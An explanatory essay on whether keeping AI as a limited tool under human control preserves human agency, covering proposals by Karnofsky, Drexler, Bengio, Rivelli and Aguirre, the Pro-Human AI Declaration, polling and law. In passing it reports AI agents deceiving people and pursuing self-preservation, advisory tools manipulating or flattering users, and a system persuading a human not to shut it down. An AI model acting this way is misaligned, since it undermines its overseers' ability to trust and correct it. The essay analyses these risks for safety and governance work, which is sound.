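# Can keeping AI a limited tool under human control preserve human agency?

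## What does it mean for AI to be a tool and for people to keep their agency?

Tool AI gives a person information or carries out bounded tasks, and leaves the aims and important decisions to that person. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions with little supervision. Some researchers, campaigners and designers want AI to stay a tool. They hope that people who set the aims and can stop the AI will also keep their agency, which is their ability to judge for themselves, make decisions that take effect, and change course.

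Some critics of this idea think that any sufficiently capable tool will become an agent. Others expect competition to reward whoever hands the most control to AI, even if engineers would prefer otherwise. Long experience with autopilots and similar machines also suggests that people can remain in charge of an automated system but stop making any decisions themselves.

### Tools and agents

The term "tool AI" dates from 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised a research group that hoped to make a future superintelligent AI friendly to humans. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the group had ignored the safer option of building AI as a tool. His example was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The user can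 change the settings to see another route, and decides whether to drive it.

Now suppose the same person types "get me to the airport by nine", and the software picks a route, books a self-driving car and pays for it, and the car sets off. The route calculation could be the same as before. Karnofsky thought the two kinds of program differ in what they do after the calculation. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then reports A in readable form, along with its probable results and other actions that score well, whereas an agent carries out A. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the second step in nearly all existing software, and so could choose whether the program reports or acts.

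He had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people in every domain. The "Tool AI" entry on LessWrong, the forum where he published the essay, still applies the term mainly to AGI. But the distinction works just as well for ordinary products. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) contrasts a financial adviser program that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. Engineers also use "tools" to mean the software through which an AI agent acts, such as a web browser, so an AI "with tool use" is usually closer to an agent than to Tool AI.

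Human-centred technology, designed to increase what people can do and decide instead of replacing them, goes back at least to the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. In 1960 he described a "symbiosis" in which people set the goals and evaluate the results while computers do the routine work, though he conceded that machines might eventually do the thinking on their own. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart set out a research programme for augmenting human intellect with computers.

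By late 2026, AI agents were common in large companies but still rare among the public. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that the survey records what 1,719 people reported about their organisations and does not count all firms. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a survey of 7,675 people in which 8% of US adults used agentic AI.

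### Capability, generality and autonomy

People arguing about Tool AI tend to conflate three properties. Capability is how well a system performs its tasks, generality is how wide a range of tasks it can perform, and autonomy is how far it acts without a person approving or directing each step. New products often score higher on all three than old ones, which makes it easy to forget that one can increase without the others.

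Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded four systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, generality, efficacy and goal complexity. Efficacy is how much a system can affect its surroundings, weighted by how much those surroundings matter to people. Goal complexity ranges from a single direct aim to goals that a system generates for itself.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Efficacy | Goal complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
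| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tool use | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The Waymo car has the most autonomy of the four and does little except drive. ChatGPT-3.5 could translate, give advice and write code, but it did nothing until someone typed a prompt. AlphaGo was extremely capable, beating the best human players, but it could affect only the game. These grades are judgement calls, and all four systems are now old, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

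ChatGPT-3.5 has a nonzero efficacy score even though it worked in what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call a mediated environment, where an AI affects the world only through people who read its output and act on it. An AI that only gives advice can still have a large effect if enough people follow that advice. Keeping an AI in an advisory role therefore restricts the ways it can affect the world but puts little limit on the size of those effects.

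Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a program that can use only a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies a similar idea to companies, with a separate rating for how much an organisation allows an agent to do and is willing to answer for. The five ratings run from "hands on" to "mind off", and according to the paper, most real applications will probably stay within the lowest three.

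Capability and autonomy are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that improving a model's reasoning may also raise its autonomy, because the system can then get around obstacles without human guidance. Developers can still make it stop and ask, if they choose to.

### Five roles for the person

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea machines remotely. The car industry has its own levels for driving. Feng and colleagues' scale is useful because it names each level after the job left to the person.

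| Level | Person's role | What the agent does | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request; may suggest actions but waits for agreement | Plan and run the whole task |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the person | Edit the plan, divide the work, take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for preferences and expertise | Pause it, comment, request changes; perhaps no direct takeover |
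| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets a blocker or a consequential action | Supply what is missing; approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | Plans, acts and gets round obstacles alone | Read the logs; use an emergency off-switch |

To show that the levels are a design choice, Feng and colleagues keep the model, the software and the request fixed and vary only the user's role. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator opens a web browser and gets suggested search terms. The agent might ask a consultant, "What do you want from this report?" It tells an approver that it has settled on a casual document with bullet points, and the approver can say yes or no. An observer receives a finished report. The agent asks the user something at both the third level (consultant) and the fourth (approver), but by the fourth it has already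 made the choice.

The names are easy to misread. An older scale uses "consultant" for an AI that a person calls in when needed, whereas here the consultant is the human and the AI leads. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out both scales, and comparing papers requires checking which scale each one uses.

A single product can also cover most of the range. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 agents on the market at the end of 2025, placed ordinary chat at level 1 and "deep research", sometimes a feature of the same product, at levels 3 to 5. It warns that people may not anticipate when a chat request will set off real actions on the web. Two of the five browser agents offered no way to step in once a task was running, and the survey found no documented way to stop a running task for four of the 30 agents.

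On this scale, a system is clearly Tool AI when its user is an operator or collaborator, and clearly not when its user is an observer. Level 3 is unclear, and level 4 depends on whether the user's approvals amount to decisions, which can't be determined from the scale.

### A loan officer in three jobs

Suppose a loan officer's work changes in stages. At first she reads each application, uses an AI system to estimate the risk that the applicant won't repay, and decides whether to approve the loan. At this stage she is an operator, and the system is Tool AI.

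Later the bank reorganises. The system now decides on each application and drafts the letter, but nothing goes out until she clicks "approve". Later still, the system decides and sends the letters without her approval, and passes on only the cases it rates as uncertain or unusual. Throughout these changes, her job title can stay the same, and the bank's policy can still state that a human officer can overrule the system.

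The second and third jobs both look like level 4 if one considers only the cases that reach her desk. But the bank's rule sends her every case in the second job, while in the third the system picks which cases she sees, and she is at best an observer of the rest. Feng and colleagues list this selection as an open problem for approver-level agents, since it may be hard for an agent to determine reliably which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

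### Four parts of human agency

Philosophers disagree about what agency is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise one view that it means acting on one's beliefs and desires, and another that focuses on the capacity to question whether those desires are good. A practical definition with four parts is more useful for deciding what people keep when they work with machines.

The first is a person's own judgement. The loan officer has it if she forms a view of the applicant from reasons she understands. She probably does in her first job, though even there it may matter whether she reads the file before or after seeing the risk score.

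The second is effective decision, which means that her view makes a difference. The test is whether a different judgment from her would have changed the answer the applicant got. Her second job passes this test only if she sometimes says no and the bank lets her decision stand.

The third is the ability to reverse an action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action and on how hard it is to roll back in practice, not on who authorised it. The bank can reopen a refused application next week, but if the applicant has lost the house in the meantime, human sign-off will not bring it back.

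The fourth part is collective say, people's power to shape the rules together. Neither the officer nor the applicant can settle alone who should qualify for credit, what data should count, or whether a machine should decide at all. Those questions go through boards, unions, regulators and parliaments. Collective say can weaken even while each individual feels free. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that public offices get some of their stability from the differing moral outlooks of their officials, who correct one another and sometimes question instructions. Replacing many officials' discretion with one system may remove that variety, even if nobody objects to any individual decision.

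It also matters whose agency is at stake. A rule that keeps the officer in charge mainly protects her position. The applicant might be no better off than under full automation, and could be worse off if the officer is prejudiced.

### Four senses of responsibility

"Who was responsible?" can mean several things. Causal responsibility belongs to anyone whose act or omission helped cause the result. Felt responsibility is a person's sense that the result was her own doing. Moral responsibility means that she deserves blame or credit for it, and legal responsibility means that the law makes her or her employer answer for it.

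Even without AI, a person can cause an outcome without feeling responsible for it, deserving blame or being legally liable. Schmitz and Bryson describe a bargain central to the civil service, in which officials give up much of their personal discretion and in return carry little or no blame for the outcomes they cause by following the rules. Suppose the loan officer, in her second job, approves a refusal that turns out to be plainly wrong. She helped cause it, but she may feel little about it, having clicked the same button two hundred times that day. Whether she deserves blame depends on whether she had the time and information to know better, and the bank may be legally liable instead of her.

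The AI system is also a cause, but Schmitz and Bryson deny that it can be morally or legally responsible. They argue that accountability works on beings that penalties can deter, and that an operator can delete or rewrite any aversion a piece of software has. Floridi and Sanders hold that artificial agents can be accountable without being responsible. Schmitz and Bryson reply that the proposed sanctions, such as deletion, are just ways of taking a faulty system down. They worry about "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility is lost because people treat the software as the one who acted.

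### Formal control without agency

Formal control is the authority to approve, override or stop a system. The loan officer has it in all three jobs. "Meaningful human control", a standard in law and philosophy, requires more, because someone can have this authority and still have very little agency.

If applications arrive faster than she can read them, she can lose her own judgement even though she still has the button. Feng and colleagues call this "meaningless rubber stamping" and leave open how to prevent it. She can lose the effective decision if her manager asks her to justify every disagreement with the system but never an agreement. In the third job, she can't overrule a refusal she never sees.

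In each of these cases, her discretion has passed to someone else. Schmitz and Bryson, drawing on earlier research on computerised government offices, observe that when officials cede discretion to IT systems, it tends to concentrate among a fairly small number of system designers and data analysts. At the bank, that would be whoever chose the risk threshold and defined an "exception". Those people may never meet an applicant and may not think of themselves as making lending decisions.

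Handing work to an AI doesn't always reduce a person's agency. Few people mind that a route planner does the arithmetic for them, and Feng and colleagues point out that approver-level agents can spare people many low-stakes choices. They add that human intervention might even make the result worse in tasks too complex for the user to follow. A person who delegates on purpose, knowing what she is giving up, is exercising her agency. It then matters whether she could take the work back. The loan officer could do so only if the bank let her and if, after a few years of handling only exceptions, she still knew how to read an application.

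## What limits would keep AI a tool?

The bank took most lending decisions away from its loan officer just by giving its software more permissions. To prevent that, someone has to set a limit on AI and enforce it. The limit could cover what a system does with its answers, how broad its job is, how much computing power goes into it, or who must inspect its work before anyone relies on it. Researchers have proposed all of these limits since 2012, and their proposals would leave different people in charge.

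### Answers without actions

Karnofsky proposed the lightest limit, under which a program may calculate anything as long as it only displays the result. He distinguished this from an "oracle", which in the debates of the time usually meant an AI that has goals of its own and answers questions from inside a sealed computer. An oracle's builders have to worry that it will manipulate them. Karnofsky thought a tool needed no such containment because, like Google Maps, it would have no goal that a misleading answer could serve.

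Some critics told Karnofsky that a system needs data to score its options, and that collecting data is already a kind of action. He replied that a tool could take its data as given and, if more would help, print a suggestion about what to collect and why. He would also allow a few safe actions fixed in advance, such as Google queries. People could drop some review steps once experience had shown that the system worked without them. That's a reasonable way to run a reliable system, but it could also leave a bank's loan officer seeing only the exceptions. Each review step looks safe to drop, and Karnofsky didn't suggest when to stop dropping them.

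He didn't design a way to enforce the limit either. When people objected that developers would build agents anyway to outrace other teams, he answered that this called for security measures against launching unsafe agents, but said little about what those measures would be. His proposal also depends on programmers separating calculation from action, which critics doubt they can do in very capable systems.

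Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, takes the possibility of hidden goals more seriously. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents deceived people or pursued goals that nobody had given them, such as self-preservation. A display-only rule offers little protection against such an AI, because what it displays can be deceptive.

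One proposal, "Scientist AI", would restrict what developers train a system to do. Developers train ordinary chatbots partly to imitate people and partly to please them, but they would train Scientist AI only to explain what it observes. One component would generate theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions by estimating probabilities under those theories. If three theories about a disease fit the evidence equally well, the answer should reflect all three instead of presenting only one with confidence. People would still choose the questions and decide what to do about the answers.

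Bengio and his colleagues would also use Scientist AI as a guardrail on AI agents that other people build despite the danger. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the action would not go ahead if the estimate was above a threshold. The agent would still act on its own, because nobody would need to review each action, but people would control the threshold and the definition of harm.

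The 2025 paper sets out a research plan and doesn't report a working system. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build one.

### Many bounded services

Another approach is to narrow each system's job. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether anyone needs a single agent that can do everything. People want translations, diagnoses and aircraft designs, and separate services could provide them. He thought that together, such services could eventually do nearly every task at a superhuman level, including building new services.

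His main example is translation. A translation service takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. It would benefit from knowing a lot of history, chemistry and psychology. But if its developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, it will use all its computing power for translating, because anything else would be waste. A system can therefore have broad knowledge and still do only one job.

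Drexler also separates building a system from using it. A separate development process, not the translation service itself, would produce the next version, and people could test it before release. People would also choose which services to build, set the objectives, watch the services in use and decide on upgrades. Drexler thinks basic AI research could run very fast with people only guiding and monitoring it from outside, while systems that act in the world would need more careful management. People in his scheme are therefore more like clients or managers than operators, and might never see most of the outputs.

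Drexler also suggests rewarding an advisory system only for correctly predicting how each option would turn out if the client chose it. Persuasion would then not increase its reward, so the system would have no incentive to mislead. If developers instead rewarded the system whenever its clients did well, it could earn rewards by manipulating them into choosing whatever it predicted would work. Karnofsky's rule that a tool must only display its results doesn't distinguish between these two advisers. Drexler concedes that competition could still favour systems that produce appealing messages.

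His limit permits agents as long as their tasks are bounded, so it doesn't guarantee Tool AI. It's also partly a forecast, since he expected developers to find services more useful than a single general agent. Companies instead built general models that can each translate a letter, review a contract and write code. A business can still turn such a model into a bounded service by restricting its instructions, data and access to other software, but these restrictions are settings that the business can change in an afternoon.

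### Procedures that people can inspect

In *A Soft Landing into the Singularity* (Rivelli, 2025), Luca Rivelli, a philosopher at the University of Padua, proposes that AI should design the controls for critical systems but never operate them. Surgeons and pilots use checklists because even experts forget things when they are tired or stressed, and Rivelli finds it paradoxical that some futurists would hand critical systems to language models, which are unreliable in a different way. A language model usually picks each word by sampling from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce different answers.

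Suppose a city wants better traffic lights. Under what Rivelli calls "mediated control", the AI would write a timing program with fixed rules, so the same traffic always produces the same signals. Engineers would test the program, and the city council would decide whether to adopt it. An ordinary computer would then run it without a language model. For some tasks, the AI might instead write a procedure for human staff to follow exactly.

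Rivelli sets several conditions on the code. The AI must write it in separate modules that engineers can test one at a time, with comments explaining what each module does and why. Engineers should mathematically verify the most critical parts where they can. They must also monitor the program after it goes into use, because even a simple program with fixed rules can behave in ways that nobody can predict without running it.

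The inspection is the weak point. If the code is too complicated for experts to follow, Rivelli suggests that they ask the AI to explain it, but they would then depend on the system they were supposed to be checking. He admits that no framework can guarantee safety against a sufficiently advanced AI intent on deceiving people, and claims only to reduce the risk. He also considers the objection that fixed rules may be too rigid for problems such as climate change or the world economy.

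Mediated control and Karnofsky's display-only rule would protect different people. Suppose the bank's AI writes a lending formula, the directors vote to adopt it, and the computer applies it to everyone. The directors have made a real decision and can reverse it. In a public agency, an elected body could do the same, which would give citizens some collective say. But the bank's loan officer would have no discretion. Under Karnofsky's rule, she would still decide each case, but the public would have no say in how the system scored applicants.

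### Aguirre's dangerous combination

In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, argues that governments should restrict AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Humans are strong in all three, and he thinks an AI that was too could replace them wholesale. He also thinks humans could no longer control such an AI if it became superhuman. He compares the person in charge to a chief executive who keeps her title but can't keep up with her staff, who all work a hundred times faster than she does.

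Aguirre would prohibit that combination at superhuman levels and encourage nearly everything else, which he calls Tool AI. He uses the term more broadly than Karnofsky does. A bot that bids in auctions on its own counts, because it is narrow and not especially capable. So does a general system that answers questions but takes no actions. In *Engineering the future* (Keep The Future Human), he predicts that people would lose "surprisingly little" by accepting this limit.

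Aguirre sets two conditions for keeping these tools under control. People must be "deeply and centrally involved" in what the system is doing and must not delegate important decisions to it. If a system does act by itself, its scope of action must come with a guarantee, by which he means a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it.

Engineers in safety-critical industries already produce such numbers. The maker of a warehouse robot, for instance, might claim that the stop button fails less than once in ten million presses, and support the claim with test records and an analysis of the circuit. This is much harder for a language model, because users keep putting it in situations nobody has tested.

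Aguirre hopes to fill the gap with mathematical proof that a program has some property, such as that a human can always shut it down. When he wrote the essay, engineers could prove only simple properties of fairly short programs. AI has since become far better at writing computer-checked proofs, but a proof also depends on the right definitions. The LessWrong commenter Wei Dai warned that cryptographers have often proved a system secure, only to find that the proof was wrong or that they had defined "secure" badly. Karnofsky quoted this warning when he criticised a plan to prove that a superintelligence would be friendly. "A human can always shut it down" has a similar problem, because it may not cover a system that persuades the human not to.

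### Compute caps, liability and licences

Regulators can't directly measure how dangerous an AI system is, so Aguirre proposes limiting its computing power, or "compute", which they can measure. The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. He would cap the total used to train a system at 10^27 FLOP, about 50 times his estimate for GPT-4 and more than any developer had used by March 2025. He would also limit a running system to 10^20 FLOP per second. A model like the original GPT-4 needs less than a ten-thousandth of that to produce text as fast as a person thinks. But Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 would have needed roughly the full amount to solve a set of abstract puzzles as fast as a competent human.

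Developers often train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique known as distillation. To keep this from becoming a loophole, Aguirre's accounting rules would add the compute that went into the large model to the small model's total.

He thinks governments could enforce the caps because so few companies make the hardware. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips. The chips could contain a lock that permits a certain amount of computation and then requires a new licence. They could also be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would stop anyone from secretly assembling a large cluster. The United States would first ask companies to halt any training run that might exceed the cap. It would then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries, and an international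 agency would verify compliance.

Better algorithms would steadily weaken the caps. Aguirre cites a study showing that the compute needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, work that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take a tenth as much in about two and a half years. He concedes that if the most capable systems improve this fast, a fixed cap won't be useful for long, and the agency would have to keep lowering it.

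The caps are mainly a barrier to superintelligence. Aguirre doubts that they would prevent AGI unless they were very low, so he adds special liability rules. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove they were careless. The liability would also be "joint and several", so all the companies involved would be responsible and would have to divide the cost among themselves. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence.

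A developer could be exempt from these rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, used little compute, or was safe and controllable. The rules are meant to place a heavier burden on the dangerous combination of high capability, generality and autonomy than on the alternatives.

Finally, regulators would sort systems into five tiers. In these rules, a "safety case" is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.

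| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Perhaps an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, plus a kill switch that nobody can remove |
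| RT-4 | Over either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Only the top tier is banned outright, and countries could lift that ban by international agreement. A developer could legally release an RT-3 system if it could provide the guarantee. Aguirre expects that most companies couldn't, and would build something else.

### Four systems in Aguirre's scheme

Aguirre gives examples of what counts as strong in each property. Applying his criteria to four familiar kinds of AI shows where the scheme is clear and where it isn't.

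| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold (predicts the shapes of proteins) | Weak | Weak | Strong | RT-1 |
| Driverless car | Strong | Weak | Strong if it drives as well as an expert | RT-1 or RT-2 |
| Chatbot based on GPT-4 | Weak | Strong | Weak | RT-1 |
| Coding agent based on a recent general model | Strong | Strong | Strong | RT-3 |

AlphaFold is the easiest case. It matches or beats experts at one task, and a scientist decides what to do with its predictions. The driverless car acts without approval, but only on the road. Aguirre says existing regulation should continue to apply to it, without the special liability.

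Aguirre rates GPT-4, an old model, below expert level. A chatbot based on a newer model would be strong in both generality and intelligence, which puts it in at least RT-2 and possibly RT-3. Under his criteria, a system has strong autonomy if it can perform complex tasks without much supervision *or if someone could easily make it do so*. Programmers can turn many chatbots into agents by connecting them to a web browser and letting them run in a loop. To classify the chatbot, a regulator would have to judge what other people could build with it.

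Coding agents are the most awkward case. Aguirre doesn't rate one, but he lists "advanced coding assistants" as an example of Tool AI. That makes sense for a program that suggests the next few lines to a programmer, but a coding agent can take a request, edit dozens of files, run the tests and keep going until they pass. A system that can write and run software can also do many other things on a computer, and the underlying model is usually general, though the developer might argue that the agent is narrow because it only writes software. Aguirre already counted o3 as strong in intelligence in early 2025, so an agent based on a better model would count as strong too. The assistant and the agent might even run on the same model, in which case only the surrounding software would put the agent in a higher tier.

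The bank's loan system does one narrow task, so it could reach only a much lower tier, RT-2 at most, even if it rejected thousands of applicants without consulting anyone. Aguirre's condition that people stay centrally involved would rule out such rejections, but his caps, liability rules and upper tiers mostly wouldn't apply to the system. He designed them to prevent people from losing control of AGI, and the loan officer can lose her decisions to something much simpler. He wants governments to apply and extend existing law to automation that is inappropriate for moral or legal reasons, such as in court decisions.

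### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Some of these ideas became a political platform in March 2026 with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), which came out of a meeting in New Orleans that January. Its 33 principles fall into five groups: human control, concentration of power, the protection of children and relationships, personal liberty, and the accountability of AI companies.

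Most of the tool limits are in the group on human control:

- People should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI.
- They should have the authority and capacity to understand, guide and override it.
- Nobody should develop superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable, along with strong public support.
- Powerful systems must have an off-switch.
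- Developers must not design systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.
- Highly autonomous systems need independent review before development if it isn't obvious that people could control them.

The group's remaining principle requires companies to be honest about what their systems can do. Elsewhere, the Declaration calls for democratic support for major decisions about AI's role in work and society, and for systems that "empower, rather than enfeeble" their users. Those principles concern human agency but don't require AI to stay a tool. Others deal with monopolies, privacy, addictive chatbots and companies' legal liability.

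The principles are much vaguer than Aguirre's tiers. For example, they don't define "powerful" or "highly autonomous". The principle on delegation would even permit the loan officer's third job, because the bank's human managers chose to delegate. The signatories endorse only the "spirit" of the principles, which probably made it easier to get so many signatures.

The institute's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human"* (Hardin, 2026), describes the Declaration's supporters as a coalition of faith groups, conservative media voices, labour unions and progressive organisations. The individual endorsers listed in *New Poll* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, Bengio and the economist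 Daron Acemoğlu also endorsed it. The organisations include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Project Liberty Institute, which noted that some provisions on liability and competition would need more detail before they could become policy. A follow-up campaign, *Support Pro-Human AI* (Ekō, 2026), is trying to collect a million signatures from the public.

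### How much public support is there?

The Future of Life Institute commissioned an online poll of 1,004 likely US voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. According to the institute's summary, 77% wanted AI to stay under human control, while 11% preferred to give it more independence. On a broader question about the direction of AI, 80% chose the "pro-human" position, with support at 89% among Kamala Harris's voters and 73% among Donald Trump's.

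The wording probably inflated these figures. The full questionnaire, *AI Principles* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), shows that respondents had to choose between two paragraphs or answer "not sure". For the 77% result, one paragraph began "AI must stay under human control" and went on to promise understanding, a dependable off-switch and honest companies, without mentioning any costs. The other began "AI should run with more independence because speed and scale matter" and described mandatory oversight as an obstacle to progress. Neither paragraph fit the views of someone who wanted both an off-switch and more independent AI agents.

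In the broader question, the paragraph that 80% chose also promised to protect children, privacy and human relationships, so we can't tell how many people chose it because they wanted to limit AI's autonomy.

Respondents also rated the principles one at a time, which avoids the bundling. 69% strongly agreed and 14% somewhat agreed that operators must have a way to shut down powerful systems promptly. Support for prohibiting superintelligence until it's safe was weaker, with 45% agreeing strongly, 24% agreeing somewhat and 24% unsure. These questions have problems too, because respondents answered them after reading six pairs of paragraphs that presented human control favorably, and because people tend to agree with agreeable statements.

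In a more demanding independent poll, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans who they would want to read a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than humans. 81% wanted both an AI and a human, 14% only a human and 3% only the AI. This is good evidence that people want a human involved even when the AI is better at the task, but the question didn't mention time or money, so it doesn't show whether they would accept a slower or more expensive service to get one.

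### How much of this is law?

Very few of these limits are law as of December 2026. The Declaration is not legally binding. Developers can choose the designs proposed by Karnofsky, Drexler, Bengio or Rivelli, but no law makes any of them a general requirement. No country has adopted Aguirre's compute caps or his special liability for AGI.

Some governments have required developers to report large training runs, which Aguirre regards as a first step. A US executive order of 2023 required this for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the government had rescinded it by the time Aguirre published his essay. No federal law has since introduced a cap or a general licence for training powerful models. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission about general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the same threshold that Aguirre proposes for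 reporting. But notification doesn't stop anyone from building the model. Aguirre also criticises the Act for exempting military AI and not treating AGI as an unacceptable risk.

The Act comes closer to his demand that people stay involved. It sorts AI by use and requires providers of "high-risk" systems, including those that assess whether a person is creditworthy, to design them so people can oversee, override and stop them. That would cover the loan officer's bank if it operated in the EU. But these duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

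## Can an AI stay a tool as it grows more capable?

Most of these limits assume that developers can make an AI far more capable without turning it into an agent. Karnofsky thought they could, because he expected that programmers would still be able to separate calculation from action. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum thread that reprints this part of his essay, includes some early objections, among them one reader's argument that people can use tools to build agents.

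Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research group that Karnofsky was criticising, replied in 2012. According to LessWrong's summary, he argued that Tool AI raises problems of specification and safety similar to those raised by the agents it would replace.

### Searching for a good plan

Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a short computer program that goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome, scores it by what the user wants, and reports the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky replied that four parts of this sketch hide nearly all the difficulty: working out what the user wants, predicting what each action would do, finding good actions when there are too many to check, and explaining the result. An agent needs the first three as well, so the builders of a tool could make most of the same mistakes.

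Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show how hard the search can be. Researchers took about 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and about 15 more to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. They had to invent new methods because nobody could list every sequence of moves. Yudkowsky concluded that a planner able to outdo humanity on such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs, not just score a list of possible plans.

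For many questions, the planner also has to search over effects on the world. Suppose a health ministry asks for a plan to end a flu epidemic. The planner must predict how hospitals, voters and drug companies would respond to each proposal, as well as how the minister who reads the report would respond. A commenter in the 2012 thread noticed that "predict the outcome" could therefore mean predicting what would happen if people carried out the plan, or what would happen if the program displayed it. In the second case, a report that frightens the minister into acting might score higher than an accurate one, because the report's effect on the minister is part of the predicted outcome. Karnofsky's tool is safe only if its programmers make it predict the outcome in the first sense.

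Drexler objects to the picture of advanced AI as a mind inside a goal-driven agent, which he traces to an idealised model of human decision makers. His bounded services, such as translation, don't need to search over effects on the world unless their developers make the user's reaction part of the objective. This is a good reply for translation or protein structure, because developers can define a good answer without mentioning what anyone does with it. It's much weaker for the flu plan, because the ministry is asking what people will do.

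A related idea is to build a system that excels at its job but is too weak in other areas, such as persuasion, to do serious damage. A model for drug research doesn't need to know much about politics. AlphaFold is already such a system, and its usefulness is some evidence that the approach can work. But in medical research more broadly, or in writing software for critical systems, the skills that make a system useful are often the same ones that could do harm.

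Bengio's Scientist AI would have no goal. If someone asked it about a flu plan, it would estimate the probability that the plan ends the epidemic, and it would have nothing to gain from either answer. If it works as intended, this would prevent the manipulative report. But anyone could write a short program that asks it about a million plans and prints the one with the highest probability. That program would be Karnofsky's planner, with Scientist AI making the predictions. Scientist AI might answer honestly every time, and the chosen plan could still be terrible in some way that the question didn't rule out.

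### Plans that people can't check

Karnofsky's safeguard is that a person reads the AI's plan before acting on it. Yudkowsky pointed out that this protects people only from mistakes they can recognise. If the chess computer Deep Blue advises moving a pawn, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, a doctor can't tell by reading the sequence whether the protein will fold as predicted.

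The obvious fix is to require plans that people can understand, but developers would have to decide how to score understanding. If they reward the system for leaving the user with accurate beliefs, it may produce a plan that's easy to explain instead of one that works. If they reward it for good outcomes, a false explanation might score well because it gets the user to do the right thing. Rewarding user satisfaction would encourage flattery.

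A plan can be bad even when the tool explains it clearly and honestly. In a joke from the 2012 thread, someone asks a tool for "peace on earth" and presses Enter to accept its suggestion. Two years later, only crickets and sunshine are left. An honest explanation would have included the harmful steps in between, and a careful user would have said no. The tool would then offer its second choice, which came from the same search and the same bad definition of peace. The user would have to catch the flaw every time, and flaws will be harder to see as the plans get more complicated.

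Yudkowsky's argument is less convincing where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. People can check a 20-move solution to a Rubik's Cube by turning the cube, without following the mathematics behind it. Programmers can run tests on code, and biologists can make a protein and study it in a laboratory. The health ministry might try part of its plan in one city, but it can't test the whole plan without carrying it out nationwide. So human approval works best where people can easily test a plan and undo it, rather than having to rely on a persuasive explanation.

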